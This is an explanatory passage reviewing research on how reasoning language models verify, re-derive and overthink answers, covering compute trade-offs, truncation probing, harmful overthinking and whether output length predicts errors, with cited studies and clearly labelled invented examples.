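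Developers can use the prompt to try to control how a model checks an answer. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reproduces a grading prompt that tells the model to inspect the steps, substitute proposed roots and look at edge cases, and not to write a new solution. This reduces the risk that the model will base its verdict on a faulty second solution, but it also removes a way to find a case the original solution missed.

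A model can repair a mistake without solving the problem again. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines cases in which a model gives a correct final answer after a trace with deliberately corrupted working. Models, especially larger ones, still did this when they were given only the corrupted trace, without the question. They must have recovered the answer from the trace rather than ignoring it and starting over, although a trace may restate enough of the question to allow a fresh attempt.

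### Ignoring a correct solution and using a rejected one

Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, inserted complete, correct solutions to AIME problems into the reasoning traces of three small or distilled models (models trained to imitate a larger one). Each solution began with "Alternatively", so that it read as the model's own next step. The models often wrote thousands more tokens after the insertion, though a quick check would have needed few, and they sometimes discarded the correct solution and gave a wrong answer. In one case, a model accepted the inserted answer of 315 almost 3,000 tokens later, writing that it might be correct "given the time I have".

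The inserted solution looked like another of the models' own attempts, so they had no special reason to rely on it. It was reasonable for them to keep checking, but not to abandon a correct solution for a wrong one. The experiment covers only one competition and three models, none close to today's strongest.

Kawada and Kellis found the opposite failure, in which models used answers they could tell were wrong. They tested 12 models on logic formulas with many short conditions, where the task is to mark each variable true or false so that every condition holds. Finding such an assignment may require a long search, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. When allowed to write out their working, 11 of the 12 models rejected at least 90% of the assignments that broke one or more conditions.

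The models then received the same assignments as suggestions from a user or a tool and were asked to solve the formulas. They adopted between 93% and 100% of the assignments they had rejected as judges. Qwen3-32B used every assignment, although it had rejected all of them as a judge.

The most likely explanation is that most of the models did not check a suggested answer unless asked. In related tests on physics and molecular biology, the models could use up to 4,096 tokens of working, but ten of the 12 typically used 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B was the exception, adopting 45% of wrong suggestions in the third of runs with the shortest working and 21% in the third with the longest. These results may not apply to models that always reason at length, but they show that a short response to a suggested answer can look like an efficient check when the model has not checked the answer.

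### Dividing a budget between solutions and checks

A system can spend computation on more solutions, on more checks of each solution, or on both. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compare these options for a single model that both solves and checks. Let S be the number of solutions, V the number of checks per solution, and T the number of tokens in a solution. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, the system writes S × T tokens of solutions and S × V × λT tokens of checks. The total is T × S(1 + λV). Since T is the same for every option, they measure cost as

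C = S(1 + λV).

λ is the token limit for a check divided by the token limit for a solution, which is 1,024. It is 2 for a model with extra training in checking, which can use 2,048 tokens per check, and 1 for a model without that training, which can use 1,024. With λ = 2, generating eight solutions and checking each one four times takes 8 × (1 + 2 × 4) = 72 units of compute, where one unit is the compute allowed for one solution. The same amount of compute could produce 72 unchecked solutions, from which the system could choose the most common answer.

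That kind of majority vote involves working the answer out repeatedly, and it was usually the better method when little computation was available. On competition mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, checking needed eight times as much computation to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to improve on the best voting result by 3.8%. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so checking became worthwhile only once there were many solutions to choose from. It helped most on hard problems, where the right answer may be too rare to win a vote.

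The ratios are specific to an old and fairly small model, but the formula still applies, and it shows why λ matters so much. If the step-by-step system in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* counts as one check, λ is about 8.5, so checking one solution takes as much compute as eight or nine more attempts. For a question like finding the factors of 8,633, λ could be well below 1. However, the formula measures only compute, and a check that uses little of it is still a poor choice if it misses the likely errors.

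### Checking only some of the answers

Another way to save tokens is to check only the answers that seem likely to need it. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, trained a small classifier to decide when Qwen3-4B should check its first attempt. It uses the problem, the attempt and information such as whether the attempt finished. When it calls for a check, the model must carry out at least two tests of its answer, which can include substitution or solving by an independent route. The policy therefore mixes checking with re-derivation. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the results were:

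| Policy | Accuracy | Total tokens per problem | Right answers changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, 4,096-token limit | 59.0% | 4,313 | 0% |
| Check every attempt | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| Check selected attempts | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| One attempt, 8,192-token limit | 76.0% | 5,124 | 0% |

Checking about half of the attempts was as accurate as checking all of them, used fewer tokens and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. But a single attempt with a higher token limit was about as accurate as this selective checking and used 28% fewer tokens.

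Much of the apparent benefit of checking came from finishing problems on which the first attempt had run out of tokens. On GSM8K, 38 of 1,319 first attempts were truncated, and a second pass raised accuracy on those problems from 15.8% to 52.6%. Among the attempts that finished, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. On commonsense questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. Dip and colleagues recommend adjusting the first attempt's token limit before adding a second pass, which is sensible advice even though they tested only one small model.

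### A test with three conditions

A simple experiment could help show whether a model checks a candidate answer, solves the problem again or just accepts the candidate, even if its trace is hidden. An evaluator would ask the same questions with no candidate, with a correct one and with a wrong one, and would warn the model that any candidate it is given may be wrong. The evaluator would then compare accuracy and output tokens across the three conditions.

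The figures below are invented for illustration. Without a candidate answer, the model uses 1,000 tokens and gets 80% of the questions right.

| What the model does | Tokens, correct candidate | Accuracy, correct candidate | Tokens, wrong candidate | Accuracy, wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the candidate | 50 | 100% | 50 | 0% |
| Checks completely, then solves if the check fails | 100 | 100% | 1,100 | 80% |
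| Checks partially; the wrong candidate passes | 75 | 100% | 75 | 0% |
| Checks partially; the wrong candidate fails | 75 | 100% | 1,075 | 80% |
| Solves again and trusts its own answer | 1,000 | 80% | 1,000 | 80% |

An evaluator can't tell from correct candidates alone whether a model checks an answer or just accepts it, since both give short, accurate responses. Wrong candidates show the difference, but a partial check can look like either acceptance or a complete check, depending on the error. The evaluator therefore needs wrong candidates of different kinds. If the task is to factor 8,633, the candidate 83 × 101 passes a last-digit test because its product, 8,383, also ends in 3, while 83 × 103 fails because its product, 8,549, ends in 9. A model that accepts the first and rejects the second is probably using a partial check.

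Real results would be less clear. A model that solves the question again may use more tokens when its answer differs from the candidate. A model that ignores the candidate would produce the same pattern as one that solves the question again. Token counts also vary between identical runs, so the evaluator would have to repeat each condition. The questions must be much harder to solve than to check, or the differences in length will be too small to detect.

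Two studies have run parts of this test. Kawada and Kellis compared accuracy on arithmetic when a model was given no candidate answer, a correct one, or a near miss, which is wrong but close to correct. On problems that a model would almost never solve unaided, a near miss raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because it showed roughly where the answer was. On problems that a model would have solved unaided 76.3% of the time, a near miss cut accuracy to 22.4%. A model that relied on working out the answer again would not have lost so much accuracy.

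Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, measured tokens as well. They gave eight models without built-in reasoning an arbitrary candidate answer, such as "1", and told them to check it before solving the problem. In one familiar puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. If the ball cost $1, the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3. The candidate therefore fails the check, but checking it makes the model write out how the two prices are related.

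The instruction to check first increased output by 46% on GSM8K, 37% on competition mathematics and 22% on GPQA, and accuracy generally rose. It added almost no tokens for models with built-in reasoning.

When Wu and Yao supplied the true answer instead, accuracy rose much further. They interpret this as evidence that checking is easier for models than solving, but accuracy would also rise if the models simply accepted the answer. Their wrong candidates did little harm, which suggests that the models were not accepting every answer they were given. However, "1" is usually easy to reject, and the near misses in Kawada and Kellis's study lowered accuracy far more. The experiment would be much more informative if it recorded the tokens used for correct candidates, obvious errors and near misses.

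### When working it out again is the better choice

Working out an answer again is better than checking it when there is no quick way to check it completely and a partial check would miss the likely errors. The earlier problem of counting towers of coloured cubes is an example. A reader can't tell from the number 1,260 alone whether it is right, and might not notice a missing case in a single solution. Counting again by the colour of the leftover cube confirms the total by a different method.

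*Solver Agent* (2026) applies this approach to calculations in theoretical physics. Separate language models review the main model's work using their own computational tools, so they don't have to rely on the calculations they are reviewing. They are instructed to derive a result by another route where feasible, or else to test it on special cases. The system withholds the final answer until the whole solution has passed review.

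A second attempt is most useful when it is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose two attempts are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and they give the same answer one time in ten when both are wrong. They will agree on 64.4% of questions, and 99.4% of those shared answers will be right. If the second attempt always repeats the first one's mistakes, the two will agree on every question, but only 80% of the shared answers will be right.

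A single model can't easily check its own answer independently. Kawada and Kellis found that Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time when someone else suggested it, compared with 6.4% for similar wrong values. Using a different method, model or tool makes a repeated error less likely.

Disagreement is less informative than agreement. In the same invented example with independent errors, the two attempts disagree on 35.6% of questions, and the first answer is right in 45% of those cases. Rejecting the first answer whenever the two disagree would discard many correct answers, especially on problems that are hard for the checker. It is better to find the step where the two solutions diverge and check that step.

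## Reasoning that continues after the answer has been reached

Reasoning models also check and rework their answers, sometimes many times before they reply. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, to add 2 and 3. It wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, although the first was correct and took only 39 tokens.

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after a model has reached the answer. Often it only makes the trace longer, but harmful overthinking turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Underthinking is the opposite fault, in which a model stops reasoning or drops a promising approach too soon.

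### Cutting a trace to find the answer point

The length of a trace doesn't show where the model reached its answer. To find that place, researchers cut a finished trace short and test what the model would have answered:

1. The model answers the question normally, and the researcher saves the trace.
2. A program divides the trace into steps, usually at line breaks, or into equal parts.
3. At each cut, the program gives the model the question and the trace so far, then adds text that ends the reasoning and calls for an answer.
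4. The program records each forced answer. The earliest cut that produces the answer the researcher is looking for is the answer point.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) ends each partial trace with the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", followed by the start of an answer box for the model to fill in.

Suppose a question asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 4 or 6. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, but 8 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. In this invented example, the model writes 1,000 tokens, a researcher cuts the trace every 200 tokens, and the trace has two possible endings:

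| Tokens kept | What the model has just written | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 40 |
| 200 | The two counts, 25 and 16 | 41 |
| 400 | The subtraction of the 8 numbers counted twice | 33 |
| 600 | A list of those 8 numbers, as a check | 33 |
| 800 | A suggestion that "or" might exclude multiples of both | 25 |
| 1,000 (ending A) | A return to the usual meaning of "or" | 33 |
| 1,000 (ending B) | A decision to exclude multiples of both | 25 |

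The model can first give the correct answer at 400 tokens. With ending A, the other 600 tokens don't change the result, so 60% of the trace is harmless overthinking. With ending B, the overthinking is harmful.

A forced answer can be misleading because it may be a lucky guess or may depend on how the researcher forces it. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell in the last tenth of its traces. The cause was a formatting habit that made the model more likely to choose option A, not a mistake in its reasoning.

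The correct answer may also appear in the middle of an unfinished calculation, so the reasoning after it isn't necessarily redundant. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) therefore use the answer's first appearance only as a starting point. They look for a point where the reasoning can be cut and the model can still finish with the same answer.

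### The model's own answer or the correct one

Studies differ in which answer they treat as the start of overthinking. With ending B, the model first gives its final answer, 25, at 800 tokens. Counting from there gives 200 tokens of overthinking, while counting from the first appearance of the correct answer gives 600.

Looking for the model's own answer requires no answer key, so it works even on unsolved questions. But it can't detect harm from continued reasoning, and it treats a model that has reached a wrong answer as finished, even though more reasoning might have corrected it. Looking for the correct answer does detect this harm, but it can't locate an answer point on questions the model never gets right.

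How much overthinking a study finds also depends on whether it counts from when an answer first appears or from when the answer stops changing. With ending A, the model could have answered 33 at 400 tokens but would have answered 25 at 800. Its answer settles only at the end, so a study that counted from the last change would find no overthinking.

*THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual length of a model's runs with the shortest correct run that any tested model produced on the same question. This doesn't involve cutting traces and requires only token counts and correctness scores, so it would also work for hidden traces. However, the shortest run may have been lucky, and no model can be expected to match its luckiest run every time.

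If the shortest correct run in the example took 450 tokens, the four definitions would give:

| What the study measures | Overthinking, ending A | Overthinking, ending B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens after the model's final answer first appears | 600 | 200 |
| Tokens after the model's answer last changes | 0 | 200 |
| Tokens after the correct answer first appears | 600 | 600, harmful |
| Tokens beyond the shortest correct run | 550 | 550 |

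### How much of a trace comes after the answer

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that five reasoning models generated 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after they had reached their final answers. These figures include reasoning that followed wrong final answers.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, used a more detailed method called step-wise truncation probing. They ran six open-weight models on 963 questions from AIME and MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Each model attempted each question 16 times. The researchers cut each trace about every 256 tokens and generated 16 answers at each cut, so they could measure accuracy at every cut instead of recording a single right or wrong answer.

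They then found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy and calculated two measures:

overthinking ratio = 1 − (tokens up to that cut ÷ tokens in the whole trace)

accuracy degradation = accuracy at that cut − accuracy at the end of the trace.

Suppose that in the invented trace with ending B, accuracy peaks at 400 tokens, where 15 of the 16 forced answers are right, and falls to 1 of 16 by the end. The overthinking ratio is then 1 − 400 ÷ 1,000, or 60%, and the accuracy degradation is 14 ÷ 16, or 87.5 percentage points.

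The averages for the six models were:

| Benchmark group | Accuracy with full reasoning | Reasoning tokens | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 67.2% | 13,121 | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| MATH500 | 94.6% | 3,678 | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.2% | 5,668 | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.1% | 10,659 | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| Average | 71.8% | 8,281 | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

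The overthinking ratio ranged from 41.1% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for the larger of two Qwen3 models. The ratio predicted harm poorly. MATH500 had the highest ratio and the lowest degradation, and the two measures were weakly negatively correlated (−0.33) across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark group. Most of the later steps did not change accuracy.

Both averages are probably too high, because Guan and colleagues chose the best cut after seeing the results. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right at every one of 30 cuts, so that further reasoning neither helps nor harms. With 16 answers at each cut, the best cut will typically have about 12 right answers by luck. The measured degradation would then be about 25 points, though the true figure is zero. The effect is larger with fewer answers at each cut. When Guan and colleagues used only four of the 16 answers, the average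 degradation rose from 9.0 to 11.1 points and the overthinking ratio from 64.3% to 74.7%.

The overthinking ratio also includes some traces in which the model never reached the right answer. If none of the forced answers is right, the highest accuracy is zero, and the earliest cut with that accuracy comes before the model has written anything. The formula then counts the whole trace as overthinking, although the problem is that the model couldn't solve the question.

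### Right answers that become wrong

Caldarella and colleagues measured harmful overthinking directly. They counted a trace as harmful if a forced answer was correct at any cut but the final answer was wrong. Their results for two models on text questions were:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy if stopped at the first right answer | Harmful overthinking |
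|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Half of Qwen3's wrong answers on GPQA came from traces that would have given the right answer if stopped earlier. On AIME 2025 the share was four-fifths, but that test has only 30 problems, so that figure is rough.

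Some of the early right answers may have been luck. GPQA questions have four options, and a model that picked one at random at each of ten cuts would be right at least once 94% of the time. Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged 125 steps, so there were many chances for a lucky answer. Caldarella and colleagues reply that, in their tests with images, harmful overthinking was more common on questions without options (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), the reverse of what guessing would produce. But the questions in the two formats were different, and the multiple-choice figures may still include lucky guesses. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the AIME results, because the answers there are whole numbers up to 999.

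Ballon and colleagues found lower rates when they compared only the answer before any reasoning with the final answer. Answers went from right to wrong on 7% to 11% of GPQA questions and 4% to 5% of MMLU-Pro questions. Checking only two answers gives fewer chances to count a lucky guess as correct, but it misses traces that reached the right answer partway through and then lost it. Reasoning still helped far more often than it harmed. It raised the accuracy of their five models by 18 to 33 percentage points, and the largest gains came in the last 40% of the traces.

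Caldarella and colleagues used another language model to classify the errors in 4,842 harmful traces from models that reason about images. Misread images and faulty logic were the main causes, and arithmetic was never the most common. In one example, the model had to say which animal would decrease in number if gulls disappeared from a food web. It first gave the correct answer, krill, but then changed it to herring, even though it explained that herring would increase.

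When Caldarella and colleagues stopped the image models after the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps, the average trace fell from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4% and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. A model can leave the right answer and later return to it, so stopping early may end the trace while its answer is wrong.

### Rechecks that confirm and rechecks that correct

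Much of the reasoning that looks redundant consists of checks. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the steps that four open-weight models wrote when solving mathematics problems. Often about a third or more of the steps were comments on the model's own reasoning. Some of these changed the approach, while others rechecked an earlier result. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed the result.

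A correction rate of 5% to 15% can still matter when a trace contains many rechecks. If each recheck had an independent 10% chance of correcting something, a trace with ten rechecks would have a 65% chance of at least one correction. The rate also depends on which rechecks a study examines. Long and colleagues collected about 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems, and GPT-5 labelled about 30% of them necessary.

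One experiment tested the value of rechecks by interrupting them. Whenever a model began a recheck, a program inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking. Interrupting every recheck shortened traces by 11% to 13% on average but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, so at least some of the rechecks had been useful.

A more selective version looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in the collection and interrupted the model only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. This shortened traces by 8% to 9% on average. Average accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third.

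The paper's headline saving of "up to 20.3%" comes from interrupting every recheck by Qwen3-8B on MATH500, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The selective version saved at most 16.8%, in the same test, and raised accuracy by 1.4 points.

Training may encourage models to keep checking. Wei and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning and found that words associated with checking became more common before and after the correct answer appeared. Successful runs also repeated their answers more often than unsuccessful runs on the same question. The training method rewards a successful run as a whole, so it strengthens the repetition along with the reasoning that found the answer. This is a plausible cause of overthinking, although some of the repeated checks may have helped those runs succeed.

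### Easy questions and underthinking

Some models reason more on certain easy tasks than on harder ones. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more reasoning tokens to square a number than to do a longer task that involved both adding and squaring. The finding comes from *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025), which proposes that reasoning should grow in proportion to difficulty.

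The headline is too broad, however, because most of the ten models in the study used more tokens as tasks became harder. The clearest exception was the smallest model, which reasoned longer on easier language tasks. All ten failed a stricter test, which requires a model to use about as many tokens to answer two questions together as it uses in total to answer them separately.

A model can write more solutions on easier problems and still use fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 4.6 solutions on the easier MATH500 problems and 3.9 on the harder ones, but used more tokens on the harder problems because each solution was longer. Long and colleagues likewise found that comments on the model's own reasoning made up a larger share of the steps on MATH500 than on the harder AIME problems.

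Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, tested 33 models for both overthinking and underthinking. The easy half of the benchmark has 1,460 questions, such as how many centimetres there are in a one-metre steel rod. The hard half has 610 puzzles and competition problems. Results for two models that can run with reasoning on or off show why a single setting doesn't suit both halves:

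| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy, easy questions | Reasoning tokens, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Off | 96.9% | 0 | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | On | 98.3% | 1,632 | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 97.4% | 0 | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 99.3% | 706 | 58.3% |

OpenAI's o3 had the best combined score, 71.1%, on a measure that penalises reasoning on the easy questions. It used an average of 235 reasoning tokens per easy question and got 65.0% of the hard questions right. No model did well on both the easy and the hard questions. These were 2025 models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

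Aggarwal and colleagues chose the questions in a way that exaggerates the contrast. They kept a general easy question only if a model without built-in reasoning answered it correctly in all eight attempts. They kept a type of hard question only if a small model with reasoning beat a much larger one without it by more than 10 percentage points. As expected from this selection, models without reasoning did badly on the hard half.

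Underthinking can also happen in a long trace. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) uses the term for abandoning a promising approach too early. On difficult mathematics problems, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 changed approach more often in wrong responses than in right ones, often with the word "alternatively". These changes made the responses longer but not more accurate. A model may therefore write too much overall and still not pursue the approach that would have worked far enough. Harder problems may produce both more changes of approach and more wrong answers, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the changes caused the errors.

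### Whether the extra tokens are wasted

When a model has to decide whether to continue reasoning, it has neither the finished trace nor an answer key. A researcher can find the answer point only after the run is over, and needs the key to find where the model reached the correct answer. The reasoning after that point therefore shouldn't all be described as waste.

A check can justify more confidence in an answer even if it doesn't change the answer. Suppose a model's first answers are right 80% of the time, and its check passes every right answer and catches three-quarters of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 85 will pass unchanged, of which 80 are right and 5 are wrong. An answer that passes is therefore right about 94% of the time.

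The benefit of checking an answer depends on whether the check could have found a mistake. Chen and colleagues found that a second solution often repeats the first one's method. Of the 13 solutions to 2 + 3, seven used a new method and six repeated an earlier one. A model's growing confidence doesn't prove that its checks are working. Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rose along the trace for both right and wrong answers, and that on MMLU-Pro the gap in confidence between the two usually narrowed.

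Extra reasoning can reduce errors even on easy questions. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4's error rate on the easy half of OptimalThinkingBench fell from 2.6% to 0.7%. A user might want to pay for 706 tokens to get that reduction when calculating a drug dose, but would hardly want to when converting a length to centimetres.

Guan and colleagues calculated how many tokens an ideal stopping rule could save if it used the results of all their forced answers. A rule that chose a separate stopping point for each trace could match the accuracy of full reasoning with 14.2% of the tokens. A rule that set one token limit for all 16 traces of a question would need 35.0%, and one that could only turn reasoning on or off for each question would need 71.4%. The savings grow as the rule uses more information about each trace, but a real system doesn't have that information. The three published stopping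 methods they tested all fell short of these limits.

Simple stopping rules can fail badly. Min and colleagues tested one that stops as soon as consecutive forced answers agree. It cut Qwen3-30B's token use by 91% but lowered its average accuracy from 81.7% to 23.2%. A forced answer can stay the same for several steps and still be wrong. Pu and colleagues set a token limit for each question based on its estimated difficulty and reminded the model as the limit approached. This lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy from 94% to 80% but raised the smallest tested model's from 50% to 80%.

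Early stopping is good evidence that the skipped tokens were unnecessary if the stopping rule doesn't use an answer key and accuracy doesn't fall. The method that Min and colleagues propose comes close to this standard. A small program detects reasoning steps that repeat the previous one. After each detection, the system makes the model give an answer. It normally ends the reasoning only if the next answer obtained this way matches and the model assigns both a high probability. Across five models and five benchmarks, the method reduced tokens by 26.2% while preserving average accuracy. On programming tasks, it used 18% to 19% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by up to 1.5 percentage points.

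A saving of about a quarter is well below both the 41% to 52% of tokens that came after the models' final answers and the 64.3% overthinking ratio. The saving is the better estimate of what a system could have left out without knowing the answer, though better stopping rules might raise it. When Min and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to stop at the points their method had chosen, it used 34.9% fewer tokens on three benchmarks, and its average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.0%.

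Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, because truncation probing requires a readable trace and a way to restart the model partway through it. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* notes that its results for commercial models may be less reliable for this reason, and that the companies could run such tests themselves.

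## Whether cost is a sign of reliability

Users can't cut a hidden trace to find where the answer appeared, but they can usually see how many tokens it took. That number would be more useful if it also warned of wrong answers. People who link cost with reliability may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A model's long answers are more often wrong | A comparison of right and wrong answers to questions of similar difficulty |
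| Making an answer longer makes it more likely to be wrong | An experiment that changes the length but not the question |
| A model with unsteady cost is less dependable | Repeated runs of many models, to see whether those with unsteady costs also give unsteady answers |

### Easy and hard questions in one test

Suppose a model answers 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. It uses 1,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 95% of them right. It uses 10,000 tokens on each hard question and gets 40% right.

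| | Questions | Tokens per question | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 1,000 | 76 | 4 | 5% |
| Hard | 20 | 10,000 | 8 | 12 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 2,800 | 84 | 16 | 16% |

The wrong answers average 7,750 tokens and the right ones 1,857, and the correlation between length and error is 0.60. But difficulty causes both the length and the errors. Within each difficulty level, all answers are equally long, so length doesn't distinguish the wrong ones from the right ones. Capping answers at 5,000 tokens to remove the errors would cut off all 20 hard answers and lower accuracy from 84% to 76%.

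Real models also write more on hard questions. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found this in every dataset it examined, for models with and without built-in reasoning. Any study that pools questions of different difficulty will tend to make long answers look less reliable.

### Length as a predictor of error

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) tested nine models on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, calendar planning and mazes, normally running each question five times. It found that unusually long output could be a sign that a model was struggling. On a route-finding task with eight levels of difficulty, token use stopped rising after about level six while accuracy fell quickly. On GPQA, the reasoning models used more tokens on biology and chemistry questions but did worse on them.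 These results come from comparing different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain them.

In *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025) gave 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems to OpenAI's o1-mini and to the newer o3-mini at medium and high effort. To allow for difficulty, their statistical model included each problem's difficulty tier, one of four, as well as its branch of mathematics. Each additional 1,000 reasoning tokens was associated with a fall in accuracy of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 at high effort.

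The decline is small at high effort mostly because the responses are longer. o3-mini used at least twice as many tokens on all the problems at that setting, and spreading the same answers over twice the length would by itself halve the decline, from 1.96 points to 0.98. The four tiers also control only roughly for difficulty, since two problems in the same tier can differ greatly in how hard they are for a particular model. Ballon and colleagues leave open whether models reason longer on problems they can't solve or whether longer reasoning has more chances to go wrong.

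Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how well length separates right answers from wrong ones. Eight open-weight models each answered 1,171 questions eight times. The study calculated the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is longer than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This chance ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

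Even the high scores may reflect little more than the difficulty of the questions. In the invented test of 100 questions, where difficulty accounts for the whole link, the same measure is 0.83 if ties count as half. Length also carried over badly to benchmarks other than the one Althoubi used as the reference. Its score fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 on them, and in most of the models no other signal lost as much. A warning level that works for one kind of question may therefore fail on another.

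Counting words that sound like doubt adds little to token count as a sign of reliability. In Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH500 problems, counting expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" gave a score of 0.807, but this dropped to 0.474 once Althoubi adjusted for answer length, because longer answers contain more of these words.

In two other 2026 studies, the link between long traces and wrong answers varied by benchmark and by model. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the lengths overlapped too much to judge any single answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's MATH500 answers into ten equal groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell by about 27 points, and Qwen3's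 hardly changed.

### Several answers to the same question

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) controlled for difficulty by comparing a model's answers to the same question. Shorter answers were still right more often, especially on harder mathematics problems. The share of failed steps in a trace predicted correctness more consistently than length did, which suggests that length matters partly because failed attempts make a trace longer.

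He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *To Think or Not to Think* that the link between an answer's length and its accuracy depends on how often a model can solve the question. They sampled repeated answers from three small Qwen3 models and compared each answer's length with the average for right answers to the same question. Length made little difference on questions the models got right more than 75% of the time or at most 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest near or slightly below that average and fell for much shorter or much longer answers.

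Part of that peak may come from how it was calculated. If a model gets a question right only a few times, those few answers set the average, so they lie close to it, while the wrong answers can lie anywhere. The flat results at either end are also partly unavoidable, since accuracy can't vary much on a question that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

With larger samples, the difference in accuracy almost disappears. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) collected at least 30 answers to each question from several reasoning models and split each question's answers at their median length. On GPQA and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the shorter and longer halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were less consistent. For example, a model that often gets a multiple-choice question wrong might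 nearly always choose C in its shorter runs, but choose B, C and D about equally in its longer ones.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each SWE-bench problem four times and ranked the four runs by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files far more often, so much of the extra cost came from repetition. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), which tests agents over several rounds of changes to a program, found that failing attempts produced 1.1 to 3.1 times as many output tokens as passing ones in the same round, though this comparison doesn't control for task difficulty.

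Wordiness alone seems to have little effect on accuracy. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) sampled 25 models repeatedly and paired answers that followed the same plan for the same question, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. For Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252 without the pairing, but the difference in accuracy within pairs was close to zero. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer answers were only 0.5 percentage points less accurate on MATH500. However, the method leaves out runs that grew long because the model abandoned its plan, and those may be the runs users should worry about.

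### Whether more reasoning causes errors

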